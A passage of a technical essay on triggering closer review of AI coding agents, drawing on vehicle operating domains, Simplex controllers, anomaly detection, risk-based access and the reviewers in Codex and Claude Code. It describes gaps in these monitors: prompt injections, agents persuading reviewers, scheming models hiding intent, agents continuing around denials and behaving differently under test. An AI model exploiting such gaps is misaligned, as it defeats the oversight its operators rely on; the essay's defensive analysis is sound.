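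A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions also can't trigger closer review, because no separate program detects when the agent ignores it. The instruction may still be useful, since an agent that follows it will attempt fewer harmful actions. The limit can be enforced if a second model checks actions against it, as auto mode's reviewer can when the limit appears in the user's own messages. That check still relies on the model's judgement, whereas a program can check a rule such as "read only files in this folder" exactly every time.

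Enforcement can occur in the agent's own software, the operating system, a separate virtual machine or the cloud service that holds the data. A flaw in the agent's software may be enough to defeat a check there, while escaping a virtual machine requires a flaw in the isolation.

Even enforced limits cover only part of what an agent does. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and the programs they start. Its file-editing tools go through a separate permission system, and when the agent controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it, though an administrator can make it refuse. In Codex, by contrast, an action doesn't run if the automated reviewer fails or times out.

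### Operating conditions for automated vehicles

Makers of automated vehicles also have to define the conditions in which a system may act alone, called the operational design domain, and what happens when it leaves them. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016: the operating conditions a driving system is designed for, including restrictions on place, weather and time of day. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that drives only within a set area, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

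According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, a developer's safety case must define the domain and also show that the vehicle detects when the conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state. The vehicle can hand control to a human driver or bring itself to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping, excerpted by MarkLines, requires the car to be able to stop if the driver does not respond properly to a request to take over. The car must also switch off any entertainment on its built-in displays as soon as it makes the request.

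On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must monitor performance continuously after deployment and equip vehicles to record safety-relevant data. A driverless vehicle may have nobody to take over, so it needs a safe state it can reach by itself. A coding agent has the same problem when it needs approval and no user is present.

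*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes an operational design domain for AI agents, defined partly by what the agent is permitted to do. A hospital robot, for example, may be able to cross a crowded corridor but not be allowed to at certain hours. Leaving the domain would restrict the agent's plan or bring in a human. Such proposals are still unusual. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) observes that most audits of AI systems examine general properties without considering where the system will operate.

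The vehicle precedent also shows how hard such boundaries are to draw. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the boundary of a whole system need not match the range of data its learned parts can handle. A car could be in its approved area, in daylight, and still meet a scene unlike anything in its training data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives the operational design domain from data but excludes learned detectors, because each would need such a domain of its own. A model that reviews an agent's access requests would need one too.

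A vehicle can leave its domain just because fog descends, but an agent usually crosses its boundary through its own action. The equivalent of fog for an agent might be a web page containing hidden instructions. If that page is on a permitted site, a boundary based on actions will not detect the change.

### Taking over while recovery is possible

Simplex, a control design from the 1990s, addresses when a backup controller must take over. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that the design pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but may contain errors, with a simpler baseline controller that engineers have certified as safe in advance. A decision module, also certified, determines which one operates the machine.

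Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish admissible states from recoverable ones. In an admissible state, the machine satisfies every safety limit. A recoverable state is an admissible state from which the baseline controller can keep the machine within those limits from then on. A machine can satisfy every limit even when the baseline controller can no longer keep it within them.

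Suppose a cart travels towards a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. At 9 metres from the wall it hasn't hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. Even 10 metres is too late for the takeover if the decision module checks only every tenth of a second. If the advanced controller accelerates at 2 metres per second squared until the next check, the cart will cover about 1 metre and then need 10.4 metres to stop, so the baseline controller must take over at about 11.4 metres.

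In general, let h measure how far the machine is from the edge of the recoverable states, and let λ be the most that h could fall before the next check. Then:

switch to the baseline controller when h < λ

The advanced controller regains control only when h exceeds a larger margin, m × λ, where m is greater than 1. This prevents rapid switching between controllers.

The guarantee holds whatever the reason for the advanced controller's misbehaviour, because the calculation assumes the worst action physically available to it. The design therefore suits controllers nobody fully understands, including the neural networks in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019). *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to prove the baseline controller safe beforehand by checking that controller's behaviour during operation.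 In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, the method prevented collisions even though the neural controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

An agent's trigger likewise has to fire while someone can still prevent or undo the harm, which may be before the agent breaks any rule. A push to an outsider's repository is irreversible and needs review first, whereas edits can be reviewed later if version control keeps the earlier text. OpenAI applies this idea when Codex starts by recommending write access in folders under version control and read-only access elsewhere. Anthropic gives a similar reason for letting auto mode edit project files without review.

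The analogy with Simplex has limits. The cart passes through every distance on its way to the wall, so the decision module can measure the shrinking margin, whereas a single command can delete a database with no intermediate state to measure. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) draws a similar contrast between controllers that act continuously and agents that make separate changes to computer infrastructure. Physics also limits what the cart can do in a tenth of a second, but an unrestricted shell command could do almost anything, so a decision module that assumed the worst would refuse nearly every command. A sandbox helps by reducing the harm that the worst possible command can do.

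Agents also lack a certified baseline controller. The usual fallback is to stop, but an agent that stops halfway through converting a database may leave it unusable. Whether a code push is a leak depends on who owns the code and what the user wanted, and a sensor can't measure either. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting such methods to language models as an open question. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of industrial advice from language models, separates the untrusted model from an independent check, as Simplex does, but lacks Simplex's formal guarantees.

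The division of authority does carry over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting what a learned controller may do, without having to verify the controller itself. An operator can limit an agent in the same way, even without a proof that the limits are sufficient.

### Estimating danger before the boundary

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor of the same name that is meant to provide the early warning a fixed boundary lacks. The monitor estimates the chance that an agent will eventually reach an unsafe state and intervenes when that chance becomes too high.

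An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is one state, and the expert marks the unsafe ones. ProbGuard then counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state in recorded runs. In one example, there were 184 times when the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off, and in 31 of them it turned the stove on next, a probability of about 17%. ProbGuard also adds a small count to possible moves that the recordings lack, so that it does not treat them as impossible.

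The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chance of staying safe from any state is an average over the states that could follow:

chance of staying safe = sum over next states of (probability of the move × chance of staying safe from there)

ProbGuard estimates the chance that an agent will stay safe, which is zero if the agent is already in an unsafe state. If the estimate falls below a threshold, ProbGuard can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. With a threshold of 90%, for example, an estimate of 86% would trigger a warning before a robot left a lit stove.

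The researchers tested ProbGuard on seven scenarios in a driving simulator. The driving software did not use a language model, but ProbGuard requires only a record of states. At a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms on a separate set of safe runs and warned before every violation. The warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and in three of the seven scenarios the lead was under a second. Computing one estimate took a tenth of a second, which was longer than the shortest lead, so that warning would have been useless in practice. Raising the threshold to 70% lengthened the longest lead to 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard then flagged every safe run. At 50%, it flagged three-quarters of them.

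A second test used simulated household tasks, with OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini in control.

| ProbGuard's response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

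Stopping the agent at the 90% threshold removed nearly all the unsafe runs, but also most of the useful work. Warning it at the same threshold led to fewer unsafe runs and more useful work than stopping it at 50%. The response to a trigger can therefore matter as much as the threshold. However, a warning depends on the agent's cooperation, so this result may not apply to an agent redirected by a prompt injection or pursuing its own aims.

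The probabilities are also rough, because the researchers recorded only 30 runs per scenario. They calculate that keeping the error within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would have required 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. Even that many runs would not correct a poor choice of facts. For a coding agent, a state that recorded only the destination of a push would omit whether the agent had read a password file an hour earlier. ProbGuard would then give the same estimate for a routine push and for one that carried the password. The expert has to anticipate which facts matter, just as someone writing an address list has to anticipate which destinations are safe.

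## What computer security learned from audits triggered by unusual behaviour

ProbGuard learns normal behaviour from records and reacts to departures from it. Computer security has used this approach since the 1980s. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning of the research institute SRI International proposed that anyone who exploits a weakness in a computer system will use the system abnormally. A program could then detect an intruder by comparing activity with each user's usual behaviour, without needing a description of the attack in advance.

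Denning's model starts with audit records, which log who did what to which file or program, when, and whether the attempt failed. The system condenses these records into profiles. One profile might cover how many files an account reads each day, and another how long it stays logged in. The system then measures how far each new observation lies from the profile. Denning listed several ways to do this, including a fixed limit and a Markov chain like ProbGuard's. Another uses the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely past values spread around the mean:

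flag the observation if |observation − mean| > d × standard deviation

Suppose an account reads 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10. If the trigger is set d = 4 standard deviations above the mean, it fires on any day with more than 80 files. Whatever the distribution of daily counts, at most 1/d² of them, or 6.25%, lie more than d standard deviations from the mean. For an organisation with 1,000 such accounts, that means about 62 alarms a day at worst. If the counts followed a bell curve, there would be about one alarm every 16 days. An operator therefore can't predict the number of false alarms from the threshold alone.

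The last part of the model is a set of response rules, which can update the profile, record an anomaly or alert a security officer.

Later systems added rules written by experts. In *NADIR*, Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues describe a system at Los Alamos National Laboratory that summarised each user's activity in a weekly profile and compared the profile with such rules. The *NIDES Final Report*, on a successor to Denning's system, describes explicit rules as more efficient than statistics for detecting attacks on known weaknesses. Statistics are more useful against attacks that nobody has described yet.

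### How current systems score accounts

Modern versions of these systems are called "user and entity behaviour analytics". An entity can be a device or an account used by a program rather than by a person.

A hypothetical software account builds a company's product every night. A monitoring system collects logs from servers and cloud services, assigns each event to an account, and compares the event with the history of that account and of similar accounts. Microsoft's Sentinel also compares it with the whole organisation. One night the build account contacts a new server (10 points) at an unusual hour (5 points). No similar account has ever contacted that server (20 points), and the build account sends far more data than normal (25 points). None of these alone would reach a threshold of 50, but together they total 60, so the system opens a case for an analyst.

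Adding up points can reveal a combination of weak signs that a single boundary would miss. However, a busy account collects more points by doing more, and the analyst has to work out what the total means. The method suits software accounts because most of them repeat a few tasks. But an agent might use the same account to fix a test on Monday and convert a database on Tuesday, which makes the account's history a poor guide to what is normal.

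### Access that adapts to risk

Denning's model monitors actions that the computer has already allowed. *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007) instead uses an estimate of risk to decide whether to allow access. The researchers, from IBM and the US Department of Defense, were concerned that fixed rules kept intelligence analysts from sharing information they needed. Organisations worked around these rules by improvising exceptions or giving people nearly unlimited access, and either way they lost track of the risk.

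The paper defines risk as the probability of damage multiplied by the size of that damage. The system allows access when the risk is below a "soft" boundary and refuses it above a "hard" one. Between the two, it allows access with extra safeguards, such as detailed auditing, a mandatory review, a sandbox, a limit on how fast information flows out, or tighter limits on what the person can open later.

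To estimate the probability of a deliberate leak, the model compares the sensitivity level of a document, o, with the clearance level of the reader, c:

temptation = a^(o − c) ÷ (m − o)

probability of a leak = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (temptation − mid)))

The number m is a sensitivity level so high that no machine should make the decision. The constant k sets how steeply the probability rises, and mid sets where it reaches 50%. In the paper's example, a is 10, m is 11, k is 1 and mid is 3. The damage also grows tenfold with each level. The table applies these numbers to a reader with clearance 5. Its soft boundary of 10,000 and hard boundary of 1,000,000 are invented. The table leaves out accidental leaks, which the model estimates separately.

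| Document level | Probability of a leak | Damage | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.8% | 10,000 | about 480 | Allow |
| 5 | 5.6% | 100,000 | about 5,600 | Allow |
| 6 | 26.9% | 1,000,000 | about 269,000 | Allow with safeguards |
| 7 | nearly 100% | 10,000,000 | about 10,000,000 | Refuse |

A traditional system would refuse access to level 6 because it exceeds the reader's clearance. Here the reader can open the document, but the system deducts the risk from their personal risk budget, and the organisation later compares the risk each person took with what they achieved. The prototype deducts the full estimated risk of each request, so many small disclosures can also exhaust the budget.

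Cheng and colleagues concede that the probabilities are guesses, but argue that every access policy is a guess about the future. The constants also have odd effects. The estimated probability of a leak never falls below 4.7%, even for the most trusted reader, and with the boundaries above, someone with clearance 10 would need extra safeguards to read a level 7 document. The paper reports no measurements from an organisation that used the system. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* also objects that a malicious user may do damage before the safeguards take effect. A sandbox set up before access avoids this problem, but an audit afterwards comes too late to prevent the damage.

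An agent's operator could use the middle band instead of simply allowing or refusing a request. For example, an agent that needs an unfamiliar software library could download it into a separate sandbox that holds no passwords, and the operator could log the agent's actions more closely for the rest of the run. A risk budget would also let the operator react when an agent makes many moderately risky requests, none of which deserves a refusal by itself.

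### A second check at login

Many people have seen a milder version of this idea when logging in from a new phone or a foreign country. The website accepts the password but also asks for a code sent by email or text message. *Is This Really You?* (Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth, 2020) studied this practice, called risk-based authentication, at eight popular online services. The practice protects accounts whose passwords have leaked or are easy to guess, and US government guidelines on digital identity recommend it. However, the services did not disclose how they decided when to ask for a code.

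One published method, from Freeman and colleagues (2016), compares how common each feature of a login is among all users with how common it is for this user. In simplified form:

risk score = product over all features of (share of all logins with this value ÷ share of this user's logins with this value)

In a hypothetical case, a user's regular browser accounts for 20% of all logins and 80% of the user's own, a ratio of 0.25. The user's home city accounts for 1% of all logins and 50% of the user's own, a ratio of 0.02. A login from that browser and city scores 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005. A login from a different browser and city, each with a ratio of 5, scores 25, which is 5,000 times higher. The service asks for the extra code when the score exceeds a threshold.

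Researchers can test such a threshold on past logins. *Pump Up Password Security!* (2022) did so with 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users of a large online service. The researchers chose what share of modelled attackers the system had to stop and set the threshold to meet that target. They then replayed the legitimate logins in order, giving the system only the history it would have had at the time, and recorded whether it would have asked for another check.

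*What's in Score for Website Users* (2021), an earlier study with the same method, followed 780 users of a smaller service for more than 1.8 years. The hardest attackers to detect were "targeted" ones, who knew the victim's password and imitated the victim's location and device. In most cases, the median legitimate user never faced an extra check when the threshold stopped up to about 98% of these attackers. With the better of two scoring models, checks for the median user remained rare up to a detection rate above 99.45%. A minority of users may have faced many more checks, and real attackers may behave differently from the ones the researchers modelled. Users with longer login histories faced fewer checks, which suggests that a new account, or a new agent, will cause more false alarms at first.

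Risk-based login works well partly because the system only has to decide whether the person logging in is the account's owner, and a false alarm delays the owner by a few seconds. For an AI agent, identity is rarely the issue. After a prompt injection, the agent still has the correct credentials and would pass any identity check, even though it is now following an attacker's instructions.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020), from the US standards agency NIST, applies similar reasoning to every request, not only to logins. It rejects the assumption that a device or account is trustworthy because it is inside the organisation's network. The organisation should grant access to each resource separately, for one session at a time, under a policy that can take recent behaviour into account. In one example, an employee in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day, and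 the system raises an alert if the number suddenly exceeds 100. Each request is within the employee's permissions, so a system that checked each request in isolation would miss the change.

This principle is a reason not to monitor an agent very lightly inside its permitted bounds. An operator who never checks what an agent does in its project folder is trusting it because of where it is working, much as companies once trusted activity on their internal networks. NIST also warned in 2020 that an attacker might induce a software agent to do something the attacker had no permission to do. The guidance doesn't require an intensive review of every action, so simple automated checks could cover the work inside those bounds, with a capable reviewer examining the cases they flag.

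### When exceptions become routine

Most security-critical systems refuse access when in doubt, but hospital record systems allow it because missing information can endanger a patient. *Federated Privileged Identity Management for Break-the-Glass* (Preuveneers and Joosen, 2014) describes the usual arrangement for emergencies. A doctor without permission to open a record sees a warning, enters a password and states a reason. The system then grants temporary access and logs it for a later audit. This is comparable to an AI agent approving its own step outside its permitted bounds, which a reviewer may examine afterwards.

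The arrangement assumes that such crossings are rare. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system and found that staff used the override too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. Auditing the log for misuse was not feasible because it was so large and the stated reasons were so often uninformative. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, gives figures for what appears to be the same study. Staff had opened about half of roughly 100,000 patient records through the override, and about 45% of users had used it.

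A trigger that fires this often barely separates harmful actions from harmless ones. Suppose 80% of improper accesses and half of proper ones go through the override. The auditors would have a huge log to read, and misuse would be only 1.6 times as common in it as among all accesses. In the earlier example of an agent with 700 crossings in 10,000 actions, harm was about 11 times as common among the crossings as among all actions.

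More staff would not easily solve the problem. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* simulated the workload and concluded that a large hospital could not audit every override, and that checking even a few percent would be a very large task. Eight years after Rostad and Edsberg's study, Hystad (2014) surveyed staff and system administrators at a Norwegian hospital trust and collected reports from its record system for *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*. Staff still often needed the override, and nobody systematically followed up the long logs it produced. Norway's auditor general, Riksrevisjonen, likewise found no systematic control of staff access to records at the four hospital trusts it examined.

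Most of these overrides were probably legitimate, because the boundary did not match the work staff had to do. Preuveneers and Joosen give the example of a Belgian family doctor who sees a patient while on duty at an out-of-hours centre, writes a report, and needs the emergency override to read it once the shift is over. Staff who meet such obstacles every week have good reason to treat the warning as a formality.

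One remedy is to improve the boundaries. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons in the log showed which needs the ordinary rules should have covered. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concluded that access rules should follow the process of care, so that permission to open a record comes with responsibility for the patient. An agent's operator could similarly look at which access requests the reviewer almost always approves and add the safe ones to the agent's permitted bounds. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that a request is safe, because a reviewer who has stopped paying attention also approves nearly everything.

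Another remedy is to narrow the trigger and respond promptly. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* reports a trial at a large US medical centre in 2018. The centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened, without permission, the record of a patient they were not treating. The centre emailed 219 of them the same night to say that it had noticed the access and that it was a privacy violation. About 2% of those emailed did it again, compared with about 40% of the rest. The email came after the breach, so it could only prevent repetition, but it took almost no staff time.

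### Objections to anomaly detection

By 2010, researchers had proposed many systems that learned what normal network traffic looked like and flagged anything else, but few organisations used them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at recognising something new. An anomaly detector is trained only on examples of normal behaviour and has to assume that they cover everything normal. Network traffic varies too much for that assumption to hold, even within one organisation.

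Mistakes also do more harm in security than in most other uses of machine learning. An online shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but every false alarm takes an analyst's time, and one missed attack can cause serious damage. The rarity of attacks makes this worse because, by Axelsson's base-rate argument, it means that most alarms are false.

Sommer and Paxson were most concerned about what they called the semantic gap. A detector can establish that behaviour is unusual, but an operator needs to know whether it is harmful, which depends on the organisation's own rules and habits. They also criticised how detectors were evaluated, because realistic public data was scarce and researchers often reported good scores without explaining what the detector had learned. Problems with evaluation persisted. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Arp and colleagues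 examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that every one had at least three of the ten methodological flaws they looked for.

Analysts' accounts of their work fit the argument about semantics. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 people and interviews with 21 who worked in security operations centres, where staff examine alarms. Participants complained of overwhelming numbers of false alarms, but many of these were "benign triggers", in which the detector correctly reported an event that matched its rule but the event had a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator running an unusual but authorised program. Reducing measurement error would not remove these alarms. The study was small and relied on what participants reported, so the 99% in its title is an analyst's impression rather than a measured rate.

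Sommer and Paxson still thought anomaly detection could be useful, and they advised researchers to pick a specific threat, keep the task narrow and find out why a detector works. Risk-based login fits that advice well. Another approach is to give analysts more context. *NoDoze* (Hassan and colleagues, 2019) traced the chain of events that led to each alarm and scored how unusual the whole chain was, since a rare event with ordinary causes is usually harmless. In a test at a company, this cut false alarms by 84% and saved analysts more than 90 hours a week.

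Language models also narrow the semantic gap, because they can read a record and explain what an unusual event probably means. OpenAI uses one this way to triage Codex alerts. Such a model can still misjudge what the user wanted, as Anthropic's reviewer did in most of the misses the company examined.

### What changes when the account belongs to an agent

Sommer and Paxson's objection about variety applies with more force to agents. A person's job changes slowly, whereas an agent may get a new kind of task every few minutes, and a new version of the underlying model can change its habits overnight. A useful baseline therefore has to describe a type of task and a model version, and not only an account. (Slow change in an agent's behaviour is a separate difficulty, because the baseline can absorb it.)

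Recent research systems narrow the baseline in this way. AgentGuardian (2026) watches an agent during a supervised trial period, learns which tool calls follow which inputs, and then restricts the agent to those patterns. Its developers tested it on only two applications, so it is unclear how well it would handle a coding agent doing open-ended work. ProbGuard needs a new set of states and recorded runs for each kind of task. The benign-trigger problem also remains. For example, Abbasi and colleagues found the detector much less reliable on harder harmless sessions.

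Speed weakens any safeguard that comes after the action. A hospital employee opens records one at a time, so an email the same evening can stop the habit early. An agent that makes one tool call every five seconds makes 720 in an hour and could copy a whole database before anyone reads the log. Cheng and colleagues' safeguards included a limit on how fast information flows out, which is more valuable for agents than it was for people.

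Stated reasons are also less informative when they come from an agent. Hospital staff often typed something useless because writing a proper reason took time. An agent can easily produce a fluent, specific reason for every access request, including one caused by a prompt injection, so a reviewer needs to check the reason against the user's instructions and the record of the run. The effect of warnings on agents is also uncertain. Hospital employees could lose their jobs, while an agent may respond to a warning only because the text is in its context, and may not carry it over to the next run.

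Agents are easier to investigate than employees in one important respect, because an operator can rerun them. An investigator can't put an employee back in the same situation to see whether they would open the same record. An operator who has saved the agent's starting files and inputs can run it again 20 times in a sandbox. If it contacts the unfamiliar server in 19 of the 20 runs, the behaviour is normal for that task, even if the baseline suggested otherwise. If it does so only when a particular web page is among its inputs, the page probably contains hidden instructions. The operator can also read the full record of tool calls and, with access to the model's internals, examine its activity when the agent left its permitted bounds.

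The same records let operators test a trigger as the login researchers did. They can choose what share of known harmful runs the trigger must catch (its recall), replay months of ordinary work, and count how many reviews it would have required. That count is more reliable than the recall, because the ordinary work is real and the harmful runs are usually staged. Reruns are also limited because websites and databases change between runs, a model's choices are partly random, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently.

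## What deployed coding agents show

Two widely used coding agents now combine a boundary with an automated reviewer. Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, and OpenAI introduced Auto-review for Codex in April. Both companies have published figures from real work, including work by their own employees. The figures are fairly good evidence of how seldom the reviewer interrupts, but much weaker evidence of how much harm it prevents.

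### Codex reviews requests to leave the sandbox

Before Auto-review, Codex users could either personally approve each request to leave the sandbox or switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues report that frequent requests frustrated users. Some chose Full Access, and others wrote exceptions broad enough to cover any Python program. Auto-review keeps the sandbox and changes only who answers the requests.

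In the opening example, the agent requested access because the sandbox had blocked its connection to an unfamiliar server. OpenAI lists four other actions that trigger review: a shell command that needs wider permissions, an edit outside the permitted folders, a call to an external tool that requires approval, and a visit to a new website in the agent's browser.

Codex sends the request and a condensed record of the run to a separate reviewing agent. The record includes the user's messages, the original agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not its private reasoning. The reviewer can look up missing facts without changing anything, though it rarely does. It weighs the user's wishes, the security policy and the action's likely effect, so it may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

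Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer still checks the retry and takes the user's approval into account, but it can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the process with a snapshot from OpenAI's internal use.

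| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer, which approved | 713 |
| Went to the reviewer, which denied, and the agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Went to the reviewer, which denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |
| Total | 10,000 |

Under manual approval, all 720 requests outside the sandbox would have interrupted someone. With Auto-review, three did, which is 240 times fewer. OpenAI rounds this to 200. The ratios depend on the work and the sandbox settings.

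In a March 2026 sample of requests that users had already approved, OpenAI found that the reviewer approved 99.1%. This figure measures how often the reviewer agreed with users, so a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%. OpenAI used the rate to show that Auto-review seldom blocks work that users want, and it is good evidence of that. It doesn't show whether the reviewer's few denials were right, or whether users should have refused some of the requests it approved.

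In the snapshot, 7.2% of all actions cross the boundary, which is the value of q in the earlier cost formula. The snapshot doesn't give s, the share of harmful actions that cross, because OpenAI published no assessment of the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox. This gap is one reason Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a scheming model, which hides its intent. They recommend adding other methods, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

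OpenAI's internal rules also let common harmless commands, such as viewing a proposed code change, run outside the sandbox without approval. When too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises users to add narrow exceptions rather than teach the reviewer to keep approving them. The Norwegian hospital logs supported the same remedy.

### Claude Code reviews what its rules do not cover

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first tier, which runs without review, covers tools that only read or search and commands that match the user's own narrow rules. The second tier is edits inside the project folder, which also run without review because the developer can inspect them through version control. The third tier is everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and work outside the project folder, and it goes to a reviewing model.

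Anthropic divides that model's work into a fast check and a slow one. In the fast check, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it reviews the same material again and reasons in writing before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the fast check alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two checks together blocked 0.4%. The slow check takes less computation than a fresh review because the system can reuse most of its earlier processing. But it also lets through some harmful actions that the fast check flagged.

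The reviewer does not see the agent's messages or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic removes the messages because an agent might persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for instance by arguing that the user had implicitly approved an action. It removes the results because prompt injections arrive in them. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to send passwords to some address, the reviewer sees the attempt but not the file. It has enough reason to block the attempt because the user didn't ask for it.

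This means the reviewer lacks some facts it needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a particular job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it. But when Anthropic tested also showing the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results, it got worse at recognising overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked things users had plainly requested, so Anthropic kept the user's messages in. Codex's reviewer sees more, so it has more facts to check, but also more text that could mislead it.

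Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing facts in another way, so the reviewer no longer has to infer them from the command. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether the project contains any and shows the reviewer the result. The reviewer is also told whether the destination of a code push is public, private or trusted.

Agents can hand parts of their work to subagents. A subagent gets its instructions from the main agent, so a reviewer that looked only at the subagent's session would treat those instructions as the user's. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, when the reviewer can still compare it with what the user asked for. It then applies the usual rules to each of the subagent's actions. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer examines its work and report in case a prompt injection hijacked it. The reviewer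 can block a task at the start, but at the end it only adds a warning to the report that the main agent receives.

When a session reaches auto mode's limit of three denials in a row or 20 in total, the user can approve the disputed action, and auto mode then resumes. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce 20 denials after about 5,000 harmless actions under review. Codex sets its limit at ten denials in the last 50 reviews, so occasional false alarms don't add up over a long session, but an agent that repeatedly attempts blocked actions still reaches the limit.

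When nobody was present to answer, Claude Code originally ended the run at these limits. By September 2026, Anthropic had changed this so that the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. Long jobs no longer fail because of a few false alarms, but an agent looking for a way around a denial can also continue.

Anthropic divides the reviewer's blocks into "hard" blocks, which no request can lift in auto mode, and "soft" blocks, which a listed exception or a specific request can lift. Sending confidential data outside is hard-blocked. Overwriting a branch's history is soft-blocked, so the request "force-push this branch" permits it. A developer's personal exception can also override an employer's soft block. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a separate deny rule, which takes effect before the reviewer sees the action.

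### Where close review begins

The table compares the two products under their usual settings, assuming that the Claude Code user has added no sandbox and no rule covering the action.

| Action | Codex with Auto-review | Claude Code in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | No review | No review |
| Edit a project file | No review | No review |
| Run a script that stays inside the project | No review | Review |
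| Edit a file outside the project | Review | Review |
| Contact an unfamiliar server | Review | Review |

The two products treat the script differently, and coding agents do much of their work besides editing through similar shell commands. In the test by Qu and colleagues, agents deleted a password backup inside the project folder, where Codex's sandbox would let a deletion command run without review. Auto mode would send the same command to its reviewer, which has a rule against irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Neither product would review an ordinary edit that replaced the file's contents.

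A user's narrow rules can also let a harmful command bypass auto mode's reviewer, since a rule meant for a harmless command may match a destructive version of it. Anthropic offers a setting that sends almost every shell command to the reviewer regardless of such rules, but the agent then has to wait for more decisions.

Once a script is running, however, Codex still prevents it from reaching the network or changing files outside its workspace if it was run without review, whereas a script approved by auto mode's reviewer has no such limits unless the user adds a sandbox. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using the feature in isolated environments. By September the documentation did not require isolation and described a sandbox as an extra layer of defence.

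These different starting points make the approval rates hard to compare. Codex's reviewer approved 99.1% of requests, while auto mode's reviewer allowed 99.6% of harmless actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions: 700 are reads and edits in the project, 250 are local commands, and 50 go outside the sandbox. One of those 50 is harmful, and both reviewers deny it and nothing else. Codex's reviewer then approves 49 of 50 actions, or 98%, and auto mode's reviewer approves 299 of 300, or 99.7%. Auto mode's rate is higher only because its reviewer also handles the 250 harmless local commands.

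The published samples differ as well. OpenAI's contains requests that users had approved, while Anthropic's contains its employees' tool calls. Anthropic does not say whether it counted reads and project edits, which never reach the reviewer. The share of requests that Claude Code users approve by hand comes from a third set of actions.

### What users approve and what interrupts them

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code, which Anthropic reports reduced permission prompts by 84%. The starting level was high because Claude Code had required approval for any change and nearly any command.

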